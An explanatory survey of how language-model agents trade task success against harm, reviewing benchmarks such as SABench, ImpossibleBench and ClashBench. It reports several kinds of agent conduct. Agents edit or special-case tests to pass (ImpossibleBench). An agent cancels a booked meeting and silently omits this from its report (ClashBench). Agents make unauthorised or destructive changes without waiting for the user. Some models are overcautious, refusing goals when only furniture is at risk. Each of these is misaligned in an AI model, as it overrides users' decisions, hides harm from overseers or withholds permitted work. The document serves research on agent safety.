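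The law could also set a minimum penalty for harm to others, which the owner of a car could raise but not lower. Goodall argues that such a rule might be hard to enforce because owners have an incentive to put their own safety first, and a manufacturer could design its software to favour them. Outsiders would struggle to prove this, since the reasons for a car's decision may be impossible to trace. Goodall suggests that governments or the industry might have to test cars for excessive self-protection.

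Goodall also discusses a proposal to let owners choose their car's moral principles, on the grounds that the car acts on their behalf. He expects that many would leave the settings alone, as people often do with retirement savings plans. The manufacturer's default could then apply to most cars, and pedestrians have no say in either the default or the owner's choice.

A car can't ask every pedestrian for permission, and it probably doesn't need to for splashes. Under the English standard of the competent and careful driver, pedestrians already have to put up with splashes that no such driver could have prevented, whatever the passenger thinks. This standard is easy to defend for wet clothes, partly because most pedestrians also benefit from traffic at other times. It is much harder to defend for a serious injury, since the injured person may have gained nothing from the trip and the passenger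 could have stayed at home.

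## What do language-model agents do when avoiding harm costs them the task?

The cars and robots in the earlier experiments minimise explicit costs and penalties, and a designer can set their slack. A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose actions, which it carries out through tools such as email or a command line. It usually has no explicit penalties or slack setting. Its user describes a task in ordinary words, and how much of the task it will give up to avoid harm depends on its training and instructions. Researchers have to infer this trade-off from the agent's behaviour. Most of their recent tests give the agent a harmless way to finish or an acceptable way to stop, so the results provide little evidence about unavoidable harm.

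### Side effects as unauthorised changes

On a simulated road, the experimenter can list every puddle. An office assistant can change thousands of emails, meetings and files, and whether a change is harmful often depends on what the user wanted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gets around this by defining side effects through permission. It introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. If W is the set of changes the agent makes and A is the set it may make, its side effects are

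W \ A,

the changes in W that are not in A. (A also allows the agent to mark a message as read after dealing with it.)

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault, and A contains only the reply. Four of the 11 models tested also commented on an internal ticket about the complaint, which counts as a side effect. The agent is in a similar position to Zhang and colleagues' robot, which treats every change as forbidden until its owner permits it.

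This definition makes scoring mechanical, but it measures whether a change was permitted, not whether it was harmful. The comment on the ticket may have been useful. Conversely, if a user asks the agent to cancel a meeting that ten people have already travelled to, the cancellation is in A and counts as harmless. The score therefore omits any damage done by the requested change itself, which is where unavoidable harm is most likely to occur. The boundary of A is also debatable in practice. Three people outside the research team judged 106 possible changes and reached a clear majority on only 78, though the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

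*Small agents should know what their tools do* sets the boundary by tool instead, labeling each one pure, read, write or destructive. Destructive actions, such as deleting an event or sending an email, cannot be undone, so the agent has to propose them and wait for the user's confirmation. This rule allows an irreversible action once the user agrees, even if it harms somebody else, as when a passenger agrees to a pedestrian being splashed.

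### Finishing the task and doing harm anyway

In 156 of the SABench tasks, the authorised changes are enough to achieve the goal, so the agent can finish without causing harm. The other 45 are ambiguous. For example, the user asks the agent to forward an email, and two emails fit the description. The set of authorised changes, A, is then empty, and the agent should ask before it changes anything.

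Across all 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. The models achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change. The ambiguous tasks raise the last figure, because they set no goal condition and every run on them counts as successful. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. On the ambiguous tasks, the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs, although their instructions told them to ask.

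Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked directly for damage in 150 programming tasks. They call a run a "harmful success" when the agent completes a benign request but also causes unintended harm. In their main example, the agent must write a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the text if the script is run again. The agent prevents duplication by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to modify. It could instead have left a marker recording that the merge was done.

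| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with harm | Completed it without harm | Share of completed tasks with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% |
| All four | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% | 61.1% |

These rates do not estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues selected tasks that had led an agent to do harm. They had a model reword each task, up to five times, until a weaker agent both finished it and did harm, and they dropped the tasks for which this failed. The agents in the table were not used to build the benchmark, so the results do show that stronger agents make many of the same mistakes.

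Chen and colleagues intended every task to have a harmless solution. Human checkers were supposed to accept a task only if a careful agent could finish it without the harm, and they accepted 84% of a sample of 25 tasks. But the benchmark's builders didn't have to produce a harmless solution for each task, so if all four agents did harm on a task, that harm could have been unavoidable.

### Paying to avoid harm

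Avoiding harm mostly requires care in the programming tasks, but in *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) it requires a specified amount of fuel. A model drives two simulated tractors that bring in a corn harvest. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over the animal (no extra fuel), swerve (usually 2 units) or leave the pasture (more than swerving). The tractors carry enough fuel to bring in the whole crop without hitting anything, and none of them ran out. The harm is therefore always avoidable, and the spare fuel works like slack.

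Brazilek and colleagues tested nine models, telling them in one version of the instructions that their crew would be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, without mentioning animals. Under that version, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met, Claude Sonnet 5 over 17.8% and GPT-4o mini over 98.8%. Terra also harvested the most of its own crop, so sparing animals evidently did little to reduce its harvest.

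The instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. When the researchers removed the reference to morality, all six reasoning models with comparable results drove over at least 84% of the animals, and Terra drove over all of them. With the reference in place, removing four lines about how the tractor works lowered Sonnet 5's rate from 18% to about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. The effect of an instruction to behave morally can therefore change when someone edits the rest of the manual, whereas a penalty weight set by a designer stays the same.

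Brazilek and colleagues also varied how much an agent lost by swerving. An agent with a fixed penalty weight would swerve at every loss up to some limit and drive on at every loss above it. Sonnet 5 instead showed a gradual rise in the share of animals it drove over, from 17% at a loss of 1 to 38.7% at a loss of 8. Terra still spared about 95% at the highest loss. No single weight fits this behaviour, partly because all nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. Some models also drove over animals when they lost nothing by swerving, which no positive weight can explain.

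*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) gives models scenarios in which they manage an operation, such as a farm, and choose between two options. One option meets the operational goal but hurts people, for instance by causing minor injuries among the workers, while the other hurts nobody but falls short of the goal.

Whether an agent can finish a task without causing harm depends on what counts as finishing. In the farming example, the goal is to maximise crop yield, and success is measured as being 10% more efficient than the industry average. If the task is to do as well as possible, the agent can still complete it by taking the safe option, though with a lower yield. If the task is to reach the 10% target, the safe option fails, and because there are only two options, the harm is unavoidable. The example of the car among puddles was ambiguous in the same way, because the passenger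 might have had a train to catch or might only have disliked delay.

Simhi and colleagues added control scenarios in which the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A sensible manager would accept that damage. They combined the scores from the original and control scenarios with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

| Model | Chose the option that hurt nobody | Met the goal when only objects were at risk | Combined score |
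|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87.5% | 44.1% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% | 60.7% |

Sonnet 4 had the safest score in the first column, but it seldom met the goal even when doing so would damage only furniture. It behaved as if every kind of damage carried an enormous penalty, so its high score is weak evidence that it weighs people's safety correctly against a goal. HarvestBench includes hay bales as a similar control, since the tractors can flatten them without consequence. GPT-5.6 Sol drove over fewer than 1% of the animals but also avoided 99% of the bales, so its avoidance of animals may be general caution.

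These preferences were also easy to shift. After Simhi and colleagues added an instruction that nothing mattered except the goal, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmless option in under 1% of scenarios. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not describe current models.

### When success requires a violation

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. For example, an altered test might require 3 for an input where a correct program returns 2. In a second version, the tests require two incompatible results for the same input. The researchers told the agents that the specification took priority and that they should stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

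If the task is to pass the tests, every successful policy violates the specification, just as a fast car with no dry road makes a splash on every trip. An agent can still behave correctly by following the specification and failing the tests. The violation is closer to reward hacking than to a side effect, but the benchmark shows what an agent does when it can't succeed without doing something wrong.

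GPT-5 passed 76% of altered SWE-bench tasks, which come from real software projects, when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests were contradictory. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, or created objects that counted as equal to any text.

In the standard setup, agents had to keep working after a failed attempt. Zhong and colleagues also tested a setup that let agents end the task by flagging it for a person. With this option, GPT-5's rate of violations on the contradictory version fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the misconduct by the two OpenAI models therefore depended on having no recognised way to stop.

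*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unavoidable harm to other people. It gives agents tasks that need something another task is already using, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. In some of its 268 cases, an agent may be able to work around the conflict. But the 20 everyday cases, which involve things like calendars and reservations, are designed so that the new task can succeed only by disrupting the old one.

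In one of these cases, the user asked for an eight-seat room for a client meeting, but the only suitable room was already booked for a regular team meeting. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled the team meeting, booked the room, and reported only that it had booked the client meeting and sent the invitations.

Across 17 models, agents completed the new task and made the existing one fail in 44.5% of runs. In the everyday cases, the rate was 26.9%. Telling agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the overall rate only to 38.2%. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict between the two tasks in 64.7% of runs, and in more than two thirds of those they still deliberately interfered with the existing task.

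### Refusing, asking and telling the user

An agent can get a low harm score because it is careful, but also because it refuses tasks or fails at them. In VeriHarm-Bench, GPT-5.5 Pro completed 53.7% of tasks with harm, compared with 56.2% for Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.5 Pro also completed fewer tasks overall, and a larger share of the tasks it completed involved harm.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) shows both effects in one experiment. Two agents share a set of files, and each is supposed to go through a reviewer to request changes to the other's files. When the reviewer is unavailable, the agents often make the changes for each other anyway, and some of these changes break an absent team's software. The researchers tried two remedies, a penalty for harming the absent team and feedback that identified which earlier change caused the damage.

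| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Feedback on causes | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Both remedies roughly halved the harm, but the agents helped each other less with the penalty and more with the feedback. The two remedies would look equally good if only the last column were reported.

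Asking the user is often better than refusing or going ahead, but it is hard to score. In SABench, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes, in 5.5% of runs. It also asked unnecessary questions on 17.3% of the unambiguous tasks, more than any other model, and had the lowest success rate on them. A follow-up instructed three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. This cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that loss occurs because nobody in the test answers the agent's question, whereas a real user could say yes and let the agent finish.

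Agents often tell the user about a conflict without waiting for a decision. In the ClashBench runs where agents reported the conflict, they interfered before the user could decide 65.6% of the time and left the decision to the user 19.4% of the time. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

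If an agent cancels a team's meeting and tells the user, she can apologise to the team, find it another room, or knowingly accept the harm. She can do none of these if the agent keeps quiet, though the formal definition of a side effect counts the same harm in both cases. A high success rate also hides the damage, because the task is complete and she has no reason to look for a problem.

### Whether any test scores the lesser harm

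The tests differ in whether a harmless completion exists and in how they treat an agent that doesn't finish.

| Test | Is there a harmless way to finish? | What happens if the agent stops or asks? |
|---|---|---|
| SABench | Yes, though on ambiguous tasks only after asking | Asking is correct on ambiguous tasks and fails the goal on others |
| VeriHarm-Bench | Intended for every task | It fails the task |
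| HarvestBench | Yes, for some fuel | A reply in the wrong format counts as driving over the animal |
| ManagerBench | Only if a worse result still counts as finishing | A refusal counts as a wrong answer |
| ImpossibleBench | No, if finishing means passing the tests | Stopping is correct |
| ClashBench | Not in the 20 everyday cases | Asking is correct if the two tasks cannot coexist |

None of these tests scores whether an agent picks the least harmful of several harmful ways to finish. ImpossibleBench counts every pass as one violation, however the agent achieved it. ClashBench contains cases where every completion does harm, but it mainly measures whether the existing task fails. If two booked rooms would suit the client, cancelling a job interview to free one would count the same as cancelling a weekly catch-up to free the other. Agents do sometimes have gentler options. In one conflict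 over processing power, the same model suspended the other job when run in one software framework, but only lowered that job's priority when run in another.

Scoring such choices requires a measure of severity, which most of the tests lack. SABench records whether outsiders could see an unauthorised change but not how much it mattered. Chen and colleagues score each harm as present or absent and leave weighting by severity to future work. Simhi and colleagues varied severity by raising the share of people harmed from 5% to 15%, and all their models avoided harm more often when more people were at risk. But every scenario offered an option that hurt nobody, so the results don't show how the models would choose between two harms in the same scenario.

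Choudhury and colleagues call an opportunity to help "conflicting" if every possible favour would harm somebody, which closely matches unavoidable harm. Their benchmark contains no such cases, because every harmful change in it has a safe alternative that the researchers checked.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) compares six kinds of harm at three levels of severity. For coercion, threatening to reveal a minor embarrassing mistake is at the lowest level, and threatening to reveal an affair is one level up. The paper uses these comparisons to place the harms on a common scale, then tests how models behave when avoiding a harm conflicts with an assigned goal. Such a scale could show whether a model knows which of two harms is worse, but a model that knows this might still choose the worse one if it served the task better. In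 ManagerBench, models rated the harmfulness of the options much as people did, yet many still chose the harmful option.
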